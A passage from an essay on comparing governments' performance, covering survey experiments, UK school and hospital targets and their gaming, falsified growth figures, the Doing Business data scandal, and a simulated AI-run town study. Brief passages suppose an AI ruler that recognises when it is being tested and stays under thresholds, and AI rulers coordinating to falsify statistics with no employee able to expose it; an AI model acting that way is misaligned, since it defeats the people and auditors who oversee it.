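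The league position did affect whom people held responsible. Residents of the high-recycling district who learned that it was in the top 5 per cent gave the council 0.24 points more credit on a five-point scale. This makes sense, because a common shock cannot explain why one council does unusually well. But the increase was only 0.06 points among people who also saw the 58 per cent figure. James and Moseley suggest that 58 per cent may not have sounded impressive for a council near the top. In the low-recycling district, the league position did not make people hold the council more responsible, partly because they already held it responsible.

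Olsen (2017), in *Compared to What?*, ran a larger experiment that gave 3,443 people figures on education and unemployment, along with comparisons to other organisations, to the past, or to both. Comparison with other organisations counted for almost twice as much in their evaluations as comparison with the past. This fits Salmon's objection to judging a government by its own past.

People are less discerning about which other organisations to use for comparison. Charbonneau and Van Ryzin (2015), in *Benchmarks and Citizen Judgments of Local Government Performance*, showed 595 people the reading results of fourth-grade pupils at an elementary school. Doing well against the state average raised the school's ratings more than doing well against similar schools, and improvement since last year had the least effect. Similar schools are in theory the better benchmark, but the state average may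 be easier to understand. Charbonneau and Van Ryzin say the finding needs confirmation because of limitations in their design.

Professionals seem to respond in much the same way. In *How Historical and Social Comparisons Influence Interpretations of Performance Information*, professional managers who were told that an organisation's figure was poor relative to peers or competitors rated the organisation lower than managers who saw the same figure without that remark. Comparisons with the past had no effect. In *Compared to whom?*, Rutherford, Rabovsky and Darnley ran one experiment about American schools on students, citizens and public managers, and found largely similar results across the three groups. A central authority that ranks governments may therefore be about as easy to sway with a well-chosen benchmark as voters are.

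### Party and the choice of benchmark

Whether people treat another government as comparable can also depend on which parties run it. In *Which Comparison Counts?* (2026), a survey experiment in Mexico, people preferred to see their municipality compared with places that were nearby, had large populations and were governed by the same party coalition. Among randomly assigned comparisons, only those with municipalities under the same coalition changed whether people intended to vote for the incumbent, partly because people came to think worse of incumbent politicians relative to the opposition coalitions.

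This is surprising if voters use comparisons to learn about the alternatives on the ballot, because a municipality under a rival coalition should give them a better idea of how the challenger would govern. But voters can attribute a rival's better results to different priorities, or suspect that someone chose the example to make a political point. These excuses are less convincing when their own side does better in the next town. Comparing within a coalition also removes differences between parties, so more of the gap can be attributed to the mayor.

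The finding is consistent with the theory that comparing similar rulers is uninformative, because mayors from the same coalition are still different people, and some govern better than others.

In the pandemic experiments, partisanship affected which benchmark people chose, but the researchers found no evidence that it affected how people responded to a benchmark they were given. Allen and Ahlstrom-Vij had predicted that Conservative supporters would react more favourably to the graphs than other people, but found no significant difference. Becher and colleagues likewise found no sign that reactions depended on earlier satisfaction with the government. But with an average effect of only a tenth of a standard deviation, a survey of this size could easily miss a difference between parties' supporters. Partisanship may also have mattered less because the benchmarks were foreign countries, which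 most people don't associate with a party at home. In Mexico, the benchmark was associated with a party, which gave people a reason to accept or reject it.

### What survey answers leave out

Most of these experiments measured opinions within minutes of showing people a comparison. The researchers supplied the comparison, and no politician was there to dispute it. A person who rates the government lower may still prefer it to the opposition, or may not vote. Becher and colleagues report that their news items affected how people intended to vote by changing their ratings of the government. But they randomly assigned the items, not the ratings, so the link between ratings and voting intentions is less certain than the effect of the items. They also measured intentions rather than actual votes.

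James and Moseley measured behaviour by inviting everyone, after the questionnaire, to spend another 20 to 30 minutes on a consultation that would pass residents' opinions to the council. They expected bad news to make people more willing to complain. In the low-recycling district, 18 per cent of people given no information took part, as did 19 per cent of those shown the league position, but only 7 per cent of those shown the recycling rate. The last figure is about 5 people out of 73, against 13 in the group without information, so the result needs replicating. It suggests that some people respond to evidence that a government is performing badly by giving up on that government.

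The best test of how a comparison affects people is how they vote. *Does the content and mode of delivery of information matter* (Arias, Larreguy and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in 678 Mexican electoral precincts before the 2015 municipal elections. In some precincts, the researchers delivered leaflets reporting what independent auditors had found about the mayor's use of public money, including funds meant for poor areas that had gone elsewhere. Some leaflets gave only the mayor's record, and others added the average for mayors from other parties in the same state. The comparison usually made the local mayor look bad, because the other mayors had misused little or nothing.

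The comparison made no significant difference to the vote share of the mayor's party or to what people believed about the mayor, although Arias and colleagues had expected it to reduce the party's vote. The estimates rule out a difference of more than about 2 percentage points between the two kinds of leaflet. The researchers think that people either did not understand the comparison or did not consider it relevant.

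On average, the leaflets increased the vote for the mayor's party, though a survey of opinion about corruption might have predicted otherwise. The vote rose because most people had expected the mayor to be even worse. They judged the mayor against their own low expectations rather than against the record of mayors elsewhere.

The 2026 Mexican study offers a possible explanation. In that experiment, comparisons across coalitions left voting intentions unchanged, and the leaflets had compared mayors only with mayors from other parties. A leaflet comparing a mayor with a cleaner one from the same party might have worked better.

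## Published scores for public services: gains and distortions

The Mexican leaflets reached voters once, shortly before an election. In the United Kingdom, official bodies have published scores for councils, schools and hospitals year after year, and some managers have lost their jobs because of bad scores. The UK also offers a natural test of such scores, because from about 1999 Scotland and Wales set their own policies for services that had worked much like England's, and they did without some of the scores that England published.

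### Council ratings and votes

In 2002 the Audit Commission, an independent body that monitored public services, began publishing an overall rating for each of the larger English councils. The five grades ran from poor to excellent, and later from zero stars to four. Half of the rating came from figures on services such as schools, housing and waste collection, and half from inspectors' views of how well the council could improve.

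James and John (2007), in *Public management at the ballot box*, studied the elections that followed the first ratings. Governing parties in councils rated poor lost a substantial share of the vote, but those in councils with the top grade made no similar gain. They controlled for changes in local taxes and the local economy, and for an unpublicised measure of changes in performance. The loss therefore seems to come from the published grade, not just from bad services that residents had already noticed.

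In *Democracy and Government Performance*, Boyne, James and colleagues compared each council's election results after better and worse ratings, using 276 elections in 134 councils up to 2007. The governing party's vote share was 3.4 percentage points higher after a two-star rating than after zero or one star (standard error 1.2), and 3.9 points higher after three or four stars (standard error 1.7). The half-point difference between those gains could easily be chance. The party's share was about 2.3 points lower after its council lost one or more stars, though with a standard error of 1.4, and it was no higher after the council gained one. A party could win votes by getting its council out of the bottom grades, but it had no electoral reason to improve the rating further.

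Voters responded to the grade, but the 0-to-100 score for services that made up half of it had no detectable effect on votes, and neither did residents' satisfaction in surveys. This supports Salmon's view that a published ranking saves voters most of the work of comparing governments. However, the Audit Commission rated councils against a common standard rather than each other, so in principle all of them could have been excellent. A resident could punish a one-star council without considering any other. The result is good evidence that voters notice a simple official label, but weaker evidence of yardstick voting.

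### Welsh schools without league tables

In the 1990s the government published exam results for every secondary school in England and Wales. Newspapers turned them into league tables, usually ranking schools by the percentage of pupils who got a C or better in at least five GCSEs, the exams they take at 16. In July 2001 the Welsh government announced that it would stop publishing the tables, saying that neither teachers nor the public supported them, but England continued to publish its own.

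Burgess, Wilson and Worth (2010), in *A natural experiment in school accountability*, used English schools to estimate how Welsh results would have developed if the tables had continued. Their method, known as difference-in-differences, comes down to a subtraction:

effect of ending the tables = (Wales after − Wales before) − (England after − England before)

The "before" pupils took their exams in 2000 and 2001, and the "after" pupils from 2004 to 2008. Burgess and colleagues left out pupils who took exams in 2002 and 2003 because they had chosen their courses before the announcement. They paired Welsh schools with similar English ones and allowed for pupils' earlier test results, poverty and school spending.

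After Wales stopped publishing its tables, results improved faster in England than in Wales. Ending the tables is estimated to have lowered Welsh results by 1.92 grades per pupil, or roughly one grade in each of two subjects, and the share of pupils with five good passes by 3.4 percentage points. Optimistic estimates suggest that cutting class sizes by about 30 per cent would raise results by a similar amount. Schools in the top quarter of the tables showed no effect, while those with the poorest pupils and the lowest earlier attainment fell furthest behind. As with the council ratings, publication seems to have mattered mainly for poor performers.

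After Wales ended the tables, local authorities still collected the results and used them to challenge schools, and schools could publish their own. Burgess and colleagues checked 17 secondary schools in Cardiff and found that 12 did so. The other five had results well below the local average. In the English city of Plymouth, only six of 16 schools reported their results themselves, and all six were above average. So the official tables made public the results of schools that had a reason not to publish them.

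Schools can raise the headline figure, the share of pupils with five good passes, by concentrating on pupils close to a grade C. If that explained the English advantage, the effect on this share should have been much larger than the effect on average grades. The two effects were about the same size, which is evidence against that explanation. But both measures come from exams, so schools could have raised both by neglecting everything outside the exams, and the study did not measure what pupils might have lost.

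Another possible explanation is the new vocational qualifications that counted as GCSEs, which England introduced in 2005 and Wales in 2007. The estimated gap peaked at 3.9 grades in 2006 and had fallen to 2.0 by 2008, so these qualifications may have contributed to the peak. Burgess and colleagues think the contribution was small, because such courses supplied less than a tenth of the points even among the weakest tenth of English pupils. Welsh schools also don't seem to have declined in general, since Welsh primary schools, where publication policy did not change, improved relative to English ones, although the two countries assessed primary pupils slightly differently.

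Critics had also argued that league tables separate rich and poor children, because better-off parents use them to choose schools. Burgess and colleagues found no sign that ending the tables reduced this separation. According to the University of Bristol's *Raising school attainment and informing parent choice*, publicity about the research was one reason Wales reversed the policy in 2011.

### Hospital waits in England, Scotland and Wales

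In 2000 the English government promised that by March 2001 nobody would wait more than 18 months for non-emergency hospital treatment. It then lowered the limit in steps, to six months by the end of 2005. From 2001 it also gave each hospital trust, the organisation that runs one or more hospitals, a public rating of zero to three stars, in which waiting times counted most. Six of the 12 trusts that received no stars in 2001 lost their chief executives, while three-star trusts gained more freedom from central control.

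Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, call the English system "targets and terror". Wales set targets too, but it did not rank hospitals, and managers believed that missing a target would bring them extra money. Scotland did not publish waiting times for individual hospitals or punish managers for long waits. By March 2003, according to official figures, almost nobody on an English waiting list had waited more than a year. The proportion who had waited that long was 10 per cent in Scotland, 16 per cent in Wales and 22 per cent in Northern Ireland.

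*Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008) used individual patient records from England and Scotland between 1997 and 2004. Using the same subtraction as the school study, it estimated that the targets cut the average wait by 13 days and the time within which nine in ten patients were treated by 55 days. It also estimated that English hospitals admitted 11 per cent more non-emergency patients than they otherwise would have, with no fall in emergency admissions. A related paper, *Did 'Targets and Terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008), found that the results of the comparison with Scotland varied between published and unpublished data, but that long waits fell in both.

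Deaths within 30 days of admission also fell in England relative to Scotland. The targets probably didn't cause this, because death rates at English hospitals were unrelated to how much pressure each hospital was under to meet its target. But the fall is evidence that faster treatment did not make care much worse for admitted patients.

*Naming and shaming* (Besley, Bevan and Burchardi, 2009) compared English hospital trusts with Welsh ones. In a typical English trust, the first three targets eliminated waits beyond the limit, and the nine-month target cut the number of people waiting between nine and 12 months by two-thirds. At first, hospitals achieved this partly by making other patients wait longer. The number waiting between three and nine months rose, and the economists estimate that without this increase the average wait would have been up to a month shorter in the first two years.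 The effect had gone by the fourth year. *The success of 'naming and shaming'*, a University of Bristol summary of work by Gwyn Bevan and Deborah Wilson, uses the term "tail gunning" for the hospitals' practice of concentrating each year on the patients who might breach that year's target or the next one.

In the comparison with Scotland, the shortest waits rose by only about a day. The two studies may differ because Besley and colleagues counted people still waiting, while Propper and colleagues measured how long treated patients had waited.

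England both published scores and dismissed managers, so neither study can separate the two effects. Besley and colleagues point out that earlier research, including work on American hospitals, had often found little effect from publication alone. The Welsh school study is better evidence on the effect of publication alone, because local authorities kept supervising schools when the public tables ended.

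### Meeting a target without improving the service

Bevan and Hood draw on the Soviet economy, where factory managers worked to output targets for some 60 years. Planners based next year's target on this year's output, so a manager who did too well faced a harder target later. A single target for everyone removes that problem but gives those already above it no reason to stay there. Shleifer's comparison with the average of other firms avoids both problems, because a firm's own success doesn't raise its standard and the firm still benefits from improving further. The English targets were mostly fixed limits, and organisations found several ways to meet them.

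One distortion was that hospitals moved effort from work the government did not measure to work it did. A major hospital met its target for new eye appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. As a result, at least 25 patients lost their vision over two years. Other hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while the government was measuring waits in accident and emergency (A&E) departments.

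Bevan and Hood's remedy is to make managers less certain about what the government will measure and when. The government would explain its method in advance and publish the details afterwards, much as drivers may know where speed cameras are but not which ones are switched on. A hospital that might have to account for follow-up appointments would take a bigger risk by cancelling them, and bringing in extra staff for one week would do little for its score if managers didn't know which week would be measured. This works only for things that can be measured. For the rest, they recommend random visits by inspectors, partly because staff talk to them. Nursing home inspectors in the United States and Australia nearly always get a useful tip-off during a visit.

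However, uncertainty can also make targets less effective. Propper and colleagues suggest that the waiting-time targets worked so well partly because the government announced them years ahead, which gave hospitals time to reorganise, and because staff could unite around a clear goal. A government that kept its goals secret would lose both advantages, so it would do better to announce them and keep only the timing and details of the checks uncertain.

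Fixed limits also led results to bunch just inside them. Ambulance services had to reach 75 per cent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. The number of responses should decline fairly smoothly with time, but some services' records had a spike at eight minutes and very few responses just after it. Investigators found that about a third of services had "corrected" their times, apparently by recording responses of eight to nine minutes as under eight. Waits in A&E also bunched at the four-hour limit, though less sharply. Some of that bunching may reflect real effort, since staff had much more reason to hurry for a patient nearing the limit than for one already past it.

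Ambulance targets could be made uncertain in the same way as speed cameras, whose exact trigger speed drivers don't know. If crews did not know whether the limit would be seven, eight or nine minutes, they would have no single point to aim for. Publishing all the response times, not just the percentage within the limit, would also reveal any suspicious spike.

A third method was to change how a case counted. Patients admitted as emergencies had to be in a bed within 12 hours, so some hospitals put trolleys in hallways and called them beds. Others made patients wait in ambulances outside until A&E staff could be sure of seeing them within four hours, which kept those ambulances from other emergencies. Ambulance services also decided which calls were life-threatening, and the share ranged from under 10 per cent to over 50 per cent.

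Hospitals could stop patients counting towards the target by suspending them from the waiting list, supposedly because they were unfit or unavailable for treatment, or by removing them altogether. Propper and colleagues found that when the share of patients about to breach the target rose by one percentage point, hospitals admitted about 0.8 per cent more patients but also suspended 1.9 per cent more and removed 2.7 per cent more. Some of the extra suspensions and removals may have been overdue tidying of the lists, but national auditors found nine trusts that had improperly adjusted their lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. At five of them, the changes came to light only after pressure from outsiders.

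Bevan and Hood propose regular, independent audits of the data to counter reclassification. No such system existed, even though the assessed organisations supplied many of the figures themselves. Ministers had little reason to create one, because they wanted to report improvement as much as managers did. Soviet supervisors had faced the same temptation and often helped factories to cheat. The auditor therefore has to be independent of both the hospitals and the government that set the targets.

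These measures would still do little against someone who knows the test and has a strong reason to pass it. Harold Shipman, an English family doctor, murdered at least 215 patients between 1975 and 1998. A later analysis showed that statistical monitoring of deaths would have identified him in 1988. But he seems to have been able to stop killing when he thought he was suspected, so Bevan and Hood argue that he would have stayed below any threshold he knew about. An AI ruler that could recognise when people were testing it would pose a similar problem.

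### How much of the improvement was real

Surveys of A&E patients provide a check on the hospitals' own figures. The table shows the percentage of patients who spent less than four hours in A&E. The first official figure is for the calendar year 2002, and the others are for financial years.

| Source | 2002 or 2002–03 | 2004–05 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official figures | 77 | 96 | 19 |
| Patients' own reports | 69 | 77 | 8 |

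Patients may misremember how long they waited, but this would explain the growing gap only if their memories had become much worse in two years. On these figures, the improvement was real but less than half as large as officially reported.

The fall in waits for non-emergency treatment is more convincing. Propper and colleagues measured the time from the decision to admit a patient to the admission, so suspending a patient would not have shortened the measured wait. An 11 per cent rise in admissions would also be hard to fake. But these records would omit any patient whom a hospital removed from the list and never treated. The death rates also cover only admitted patients, and would not reflect the eye patients who lost their vision.

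This helps to explain why Bevan and Hood documented serious harm while the statistical studies, one of which Bevan co-wrote, found little. Individual cases prove that harm occurred but not how common it was. The statistics make widespread harm to treated patients unlikely, but they don't cover people who never received treatment. The targets probably did more good than harm, since they ended very long waits across a whole country, while the studies that Bevan and Hood cite found gaming in between 7 and 33 per cent of the organisations examined. Nobody can be sure, because the losses were in areas that nobody measured. A hospital's star rating, for instance, bore no relation to the quality of its intensive care for adults.

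A minority of organisations can ruin a comparison by cheating. Suppose one ambulance service reaches 68 per cent of emergencies within eight minutes and another reaches 73 per cent. If the first records another 9 per cent of its responses as slightly faster than they were, it reports 77 per cent and meets the target, while the better, honest service misses it. If both had added 9 points, the ranking would still have been right. Managers of honest services can see that honesty puts them at a disadvantage, and Bevan and Hood expect some of them to start gaming too.

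## How governments have falsified figures and steered comparisons

Hospitals and ambulance services gamed scores that others had designed, but a national government has more ways to distort a comparison. It often compiles the figures itself, it can pressure the press and the organizations that publish rankings, and it can choose when some of its costs fall due.

### Growth figures and satellite lights

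The best evidence of false figures comes from satellite images of the Earth at night. Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, compared the growth that governments reported with the growth in night-time light. Places become brighter as their economies grow, and a government can hardly fake the light. In simplified form, his test is

reported growth = (a + b × autocracy) × growth in light

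Here a is the growth that a democracy reports for each 1 per cent increase in light, and b is the extra growth that an autocracy reports for the same increase. If both kinds of government reported honestly, and light tracked output equally well in both, b would be zero.

The Becker Friedman Institute's research summary *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* reports that autocracies overstated yearly growth by about 35 per cent, based on data for 184 countries between 1992 and 2013. At that rate, true growth of 2 per cent would be reported as 2.7 per cent. Over the whole period, an economy growing by 2 per cent a year would become 52 per cent larger but appear to be 75 per cent larger.

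Exaggeration on this scale can reverse a comparison. An autocracy growing by 3 per cent would report about 4 per cent and appear to outpace a neighbour that accurately reported 3.5 per cent. In the Harris School of Public Policy's interview *Luis Martinez Exposes Way Dictators Exaggerate Economic Performance* (2022), Martinez says that official figures put only five democracies among the 20 fastest-growing economies of the period, and that his correction raised the number to ten.

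The gap could have innocent causes, such as autocracies growing in industries that need little light. Martinez (2017) tested for differences in industry, urbanisation, access to electricity and the skill of statistical offices in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?*, an earlier version of the study that covers fewer years. None of them explained the gap. The light data are also imperfect. Gibson, in *Better Night Lights Data, For Longer*, criticises the older satellite series, which ended in 2013, for blurring and for not registering further brightening in places that were already very bright. If autocracies grew mainly in such places, accurately reported growth would look exaggerated, though Martinez allowed for this too.

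The pattern of the gap is more persuasive, because blurred images would not produce it. The gap was larger in years of weak growth and in the year before an election. Among poor countries that qualified for cheap World Bank loans and grants, it appeared only after national income had passed the limit for this aid, when governments no longer gained by looking poor. It also appeared in public spending and investment, for which the government is the main source, but not in exports and imports, which trading partners also record.

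The gap was also absent in countries that had signed up to the International Monetary Fund's stricter standard for publishing statistics. The standard may have discouraged falsification, or governments that already reported honestly may have been more likely to sign. Either way, a citizen has more reason to trust growth figures from a country that has signed.

The 35 per cent is an average, so none of this shows whether a particular government lied. With the correction from the earlier version, China's economy grew to about two and a half times its starting size between 1992 and 2008, instead of more than tripling. But other researchers have found Chinese national figures to be accurate, or even too low.

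### Promotion by growth in China

Chinese provincial leaders report their provinces' economic growth to superiors in Beijing, who are supposed to promote those whose provinces grow fastest. Researchers disagree about whether this promotion tournament exists.

The best-known evidence that Chinese officials were rewarded for growth comes from the economists Hongbin Li and Li-An Zhou, who found in 2005 that provincial leaders with faster growth were more likely to be promoted and less likely to lose their posts. But the political scientists Victor Shih, Christopher Adolph and Mingxing Liu reported in 2012 that ties to top leaders, education and the revenue a province collected helped officials rise in the party's ranks, while growth did not.

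False figures make it harder to settle whether Beijing promotes provincial officials for economic growth. Martinez cites work by Jeremy Wallace showing that these officials exaggerate the growth they report to the national government. If the most ambitious officials exaggerate most, promotions that follow high reported growth may partly reward exaggeration. The exaggeration is decent evidence that officials believe growth matters to their careers, since they would otherwise have little reason to exaggerate, but it doesn't show that Beijing actually promotes them for it.

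Beijing could still rank the provinces correctly if they all exaggerated by the same proportion. But when some exaggerate more than others, Beijing promotes the wrong officials and teaches the rest to exaggerate more.

### Pressure on whoever keeps the score

When an outside body does the scoring, a government loses direct control over the result but can still influence it. From the early 2000s the World Bank published *Doing Business*, a yearly report that ranked countries by how easy their rules made it to run a company. Governments cared a great deal about their rank. According to the Center for Global Development's *The Data Manipulation Scandal*, written by a member of a panel that reviewed *Doing Business*, Rwanda's president set up a government unit to raise the country's score, and Narendra Modi campaigned for re-election on India's rising rank.

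Machen, Jones and colleagues (2021), lawyers hired by the World Bank, reviewed 80,000 documents and interviewed more than three dozen people for *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020*. They found that in October 2017 the Doing Business team had finished a report that placed China 85th, seven places lower than the year before. China's score had improved, but the scores of countries ranked close to it had improved more. Senior Chinese officials had been complaining about the ranking for months, and the Bank was negotiating with its member governments, including China, for more capital.

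Aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, asked what would happen if the team added Hong Kong's data to China's. That would have raised China to 70th, but Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, ruled it out for political reasons. Another idea was to count only the better of the two Chinese cities in the survey, but that rule would have raised other countries too.

A small group then looked for individual entries that it could defend changing without affecting other countries. One was the credit China received for a law on secured loans. The group could use it because experts disagreed about the law's effect and no other country had it. Three such changes put China back at 78th, its rank the year before. A change to a ranking's method applies to every country, which makes it harder to favour one, so the group changed judgements that applied only to China.

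The 2020 edition had similar problems. Staff raised Saudi Arabia's score so it would pass Jordan on a list of the most improved countries. Saudi Arabia was also a large buyer of the Bank's advice, including advice on how to do better in the report. Azerbaijan's score fell because a director who distrusted its government ordered staff to leave out reforms, even though they had confirmed most of the data. BloombergQuint's *World Bank Corrects Country Rankings After Probe of Altered Data* gives the corrected results.

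| Country | Edition | Published result | Corrected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 2018 | 78th | 85th |
| Saudi Arabia | 2020 | Most improved | Not the most improved |
| Azerbaijan | 2020 | Not among the ten most improved | Among the ten most improved |
| United Arab Emirates | 2020 | 16th | 16th, with a slightly lower score |

Georgieva, who later headed the International Monetary Fund, denies asking anyone to manipulate data. In October 2021 the Fund's board said the evidence did not conclusively show that she played an improper role. Machen and colleagues also say that nothing in their findings implies misconduct by Chinese officials. Who gave which order matters less here than whether the figures were wrong. The Center for Global Development points out that two earlier reviews inside the Bank had already found that they were.

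*Data Integrity in the Production Process of the Doing Business Report* (2020), by the World Bank's auditors, explains how the data manipulation came to light. Nine of the 15 team members the auditors interviewed said they had felt pressure to manipulate data, and eight said they had done so. Those eight reported it in June 2020, more than two and a half years after China's score was changed. They had kept quiet because they feared retaliation, and some were on short contracts and could have lost the right to live in the United States along with their jobs. According to Machen and colleagues, the staff spoke up only after the manager they feared most had left.

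Even the Bank's chief economist, Paul Romer, had not exposed the altered Chinese figures. In January 2018, less than three months after they were published, he told the *Wall Street Journal* that political motives had tainted the rankings. Within days he said that he had seen no sign of manipulated numbers, and he resigned soon afterwards.

Ordinary checks would probably have missed the nine improper changes too. They were in two editions, each of which used about 490,000 data points, so an auditor who checked 1,000 entries at random would have had less than a 1 per cent chance of finding even one. But all nine were among just 112 changes that the team made in three editions after circulating the draft within the Bank, and they were the only ones without a properly documented reason. An auditor who looked for late, unexplained changes could have found all nine in an afternoon.

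When the Bank announced the end of *Doing Business* in September 2021, it called trust in its research vital (World Bank, 2021). The Bank's *General Methodology* for the successor, *Business Ready*, promises public data and adds surveys of firms to expert opinions. Site Selection's *New World Bank Business Ready Rankings Offer a More Transparent Version* reports that anyone can now recalculate the results from the raw data. Recalculating them would expose a score that doesn't follow from the data, but not a changed entry with a plausible excuse, like the one about the Chinese law, unless the Bank also published each late change and the reason for it.

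### Turning attention abroad

A government can also try to influence what people look at without changing the figures. Field, Kliger and colleagues (2018), in *Framing and Agenda-setting in Russian News*, studied more than 100,000 articles published between 2003 and 2016 in *Izvestia*, a widely read newspaper under strong government influence. The share of articles that mentioned the United States at least twice was higher in years when Russia's GDP was lower, with a correlation of −0.83 (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship).

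Fourteen yearly figures can't show which came first, so the researchers also looked at monthly changes. A fall in the Russian stock market predicted more coverage of the United States the following month, but changes in coverage did not predict the stock market. The effect is small. If 20 per cent of articles normally mention the United States, a 10 per cent fall in stock prices would raise that to about 20.6 per cent.

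The articles also tended to emphasise American moral failings and threats to the United States. Field and colleagues detected this by translating lists of words that mark particular themes in American news and looking for related words in Russian. The method is rough. In a test on English articles, it picked the main theme from 15 options correctly 57 per cent of the time.

Field and colleagues call this a strategy of distraction, but their figures don't prove intent. An event in the United States, such as the financial crisis of 2008, can both hurt the Russian stock market and fill Russian newspapers. The month's delay doesn't rule out this explanation. Distraction is also consistent with earlier research they cite, which found that state-controlled Russian media blamed foreign officials for bad economic news and credited Russian officials with good news.

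For yardstick competition, the subject of foreign coverage matters as much as the amount. A Russian reader who learns about American crime or hypocrisy has a foreign benchmark, but it doesn't help them judge how well the Russian government manages the economy. The obvious defence is access to newspapers that the government doesn't influence, since a reader with only one paper can't know what an ordinary month's coverage should look like.

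### Sharing the blame at home

German state leaders had less control over which figures people looked at during the pandemic, because a national agency published infection rates for all 16 states and the public followed them closely. In *Autonomy and accountability*, Barbaro, van Ewijk and Rode (2025) collected 600 statements in which the leaders spoke about their own role, other states' role or the federal government's role. They graded each statement from 1 (the state acts alone) to 4 (the federal government should do more or is to blame).

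When infections in a state were low compared with the national rate, its leader tended to stress the state's own decisions. When they were high, the leader tended to call for joint or national action. About 58 per cent of all statements leaned towards joint or national action. The estimates imply that this share would rise to about 70 per cent if a state's infection rate doubled while the national rate stayed the same. Barbaro and colleagues describe the effect as a rough doubling of the odds, but they use natural logarithms, so the odds roughly double when infections rise 2.7-fold. The effect was stronger in the days just after the leaders' national conferences, when public attention was highest.

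This suggests that leaders know how they compare and adjust what they say about responsibility. It is weaker evidence that any one leader changed position as infections rose, because the estimates were smaller and no longer distinguishable from zero when the researchers compared each state only with itself over time. The researchers also graded claims about responsibility, not comparisons, although in one of their examples the leader of Lower Saxony said that the state was doing much better than the national average and credited its own policies.

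A leader who is behind can't easily dispute the infection figures, but can argue that they reflect a decision all 16 states took together. If that's true, the comparison reveals less, because everyone followed the same policy. If it's false, the claim would be easier to refute if the rules made clear who decides what, but in Germany the states and the federal government share power over public health. The study could not determine whether the tactic won any votes.

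### Costs that arrive after the judgement

Suppose two similar towns each need to spend 100 per household every year to keep their roads sound. Town A does so. Town B spends nothing on its roads for the four years before an election and charges each household 100 less a year. Anyone who compares only the bills will prefer town B's mayor. If repairing the neglected roads then costs 600 per household, town B's residents have saved 400 and owe 600. A town can also keep its bills low before an election by borrowing, but its residents must later repay the lender.

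Comparing spending makes the temptation to put off repairs worse, because a mayor who pays for them on time looks expensive next to one who doesn't. If both mayors neglect the roads, the comparison won't reveal it.

Neglect can continue even after inspectors document it. In January 2022 the Fern Hollow Bridge in Pittsburgh collapsed, and federal investigators later blamed the city's failure to act on repeated recommendations from inspectors. Nothing suggests that the city neglected the bridge to look good beside its neighbours. But inspectors had been reporting the problems for years, while residents could see only that the bridge was open.

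Debt also changes how a bad ruler behaves, according to Besley's LSE lecture slides. The bad ruler in the earlier example can grab 100 now and lose office, or take 30 now while pretending to be good and 100 next term. If money next term is worth 80 per cent of money now, pretending is worth 30 + 80 = 110, so the ruler pretends. If the ruler can also borrow 40, grabbing everything now yields 140, which is more than pretending is worth. Voters then learn that the ruler was bad, but the next government has to repay the loan.

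Besley's remedy is a limit on the deficit. In the example, with a limit of 5, the ruler could grab at most 105, which is less than 110, so the ruler would go back to pretending. Even a looser limit that leaves behaviour unchanged helps voters in the model, because it reduces the debt a bad ruler can leave behind.

Limits also give governments a reason to hide what they owe. Martinez mentions research on creative accounting by European governments trying to get round the European Union's budget rules. In the best-known case, Greece revised its expected 2009 deficit from 3.7 per cent of GDP to 12.5 per cent in October of that year, the month of a national election. The recession and extra spending explained part of the increase, but the European Commission found serious faults in the statistics. A deficit limit therefore needs accountants who are independent of the government. A fair comparison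 of two towns also needs to include their debts and the state of their roads as well as their tax bills.

### Who could have found out

Most citizens could not have detected the false growth figures. For a household with an income of 20,000, the difference between growth of 2 per cent and 2.7 per cent is 140 a year, easily lost among ordinary changes in pay and prices. Detecting the falsification took satellite data that no dictator controlled and an economist who knew how to use it. The Russian newspaper was public, but noticing the pattern required counting words in 100,000 articles.

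People are better at spotting false figures about things they deal with every day. In Argentina, the economist Alberto Cavallo used prices from online shops to show that the government was manipulating its inflation figures. Shoppers knew those prices too, and later research cited by Martinez found that households interpreted the doubtful official figures in a sophisticated way. Martinez also says that a catastrophe is hard to hide, and gives Venezuela as an example. This fits Salmon's view that comparison works best when gaps are large. A German could likewise have used the published infection rates and a few months of old speeches to check whether a state leader's story had changed.

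Roads and debts fall between these cases. Anyone can see potholes, but finding a corroded bridge support takes an inspector, and finding a hidden loan takes an auditor or a new government with a reason to examine the accounts.

*Doing Business* was different because no outside measure could have shown whether its figures were right. The report relied on expert opinions about an imaginary company, and the Bank did not publish the individual answers. Only the people who had changed the figures could be sure that the figures were wrong. They could recognise this without special training, but they had to be able to say so without losing their jobs.

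Both kinds of safeguard could be harder to keep under an AI ruler. Trade figures are hard to fake because the partner country keeps its own record and has no reason to falsify it. That safeguard might fail if the two countries' AI rulers coordinated. If an AI system both governed and compiled the statistics, there might be no employee who knew that a figure was false. Residents would then need people outside the system to collect at least some of the figures, in jobs the ruler could not take away.

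## AI governments so far: simulated towns and small real trials

No AI system makes the main decisions for a real town, so nobody can yet compare two AI rulers by their towns' tax bills or waiting times. In May 2026 Emergence AI, a startup that makes AI for businesses, published the nearest equivalent, a study of five simulated towns. The towns were set up alike except for the AI models controlling their residents.

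### How the towns worked

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated town with ten residents and more than 40 places, including a town hall, a library and a police station. Each resident is an agent, a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses the next action from a list of more than 120. The agents could talk, trade, publish blog posts and propose laws. They could also punch each other, steal and burn buildings, although the rules prohibited all three.

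Agents lost energy constantly and died if they ran out. Recharging cost credits. Each agent began with three credits and could earn more by presenting its achievements to the others, who voted on which agents deserved a grant. Any agent could put a proposal to the town hall, and it passed if 70 per cent of agents supported it. Successful proposals changed the simulation itself, for example by amending the constitution or removing an agent.

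The map, roles, rules, starting credits, weather and news were the same in every town. In four towns, one model ran all ten agents: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast or OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. The fifth had three Gemini agents, three Grok agents, two Claude agents and two GPT-5-mini agents. Each run lasted 15 days.

The towns have the same circumstances but different rulers, which is close to the theory's ideal comparison. A large gap between them must therefore come from the models or from chance.

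### Five towns, several rankings

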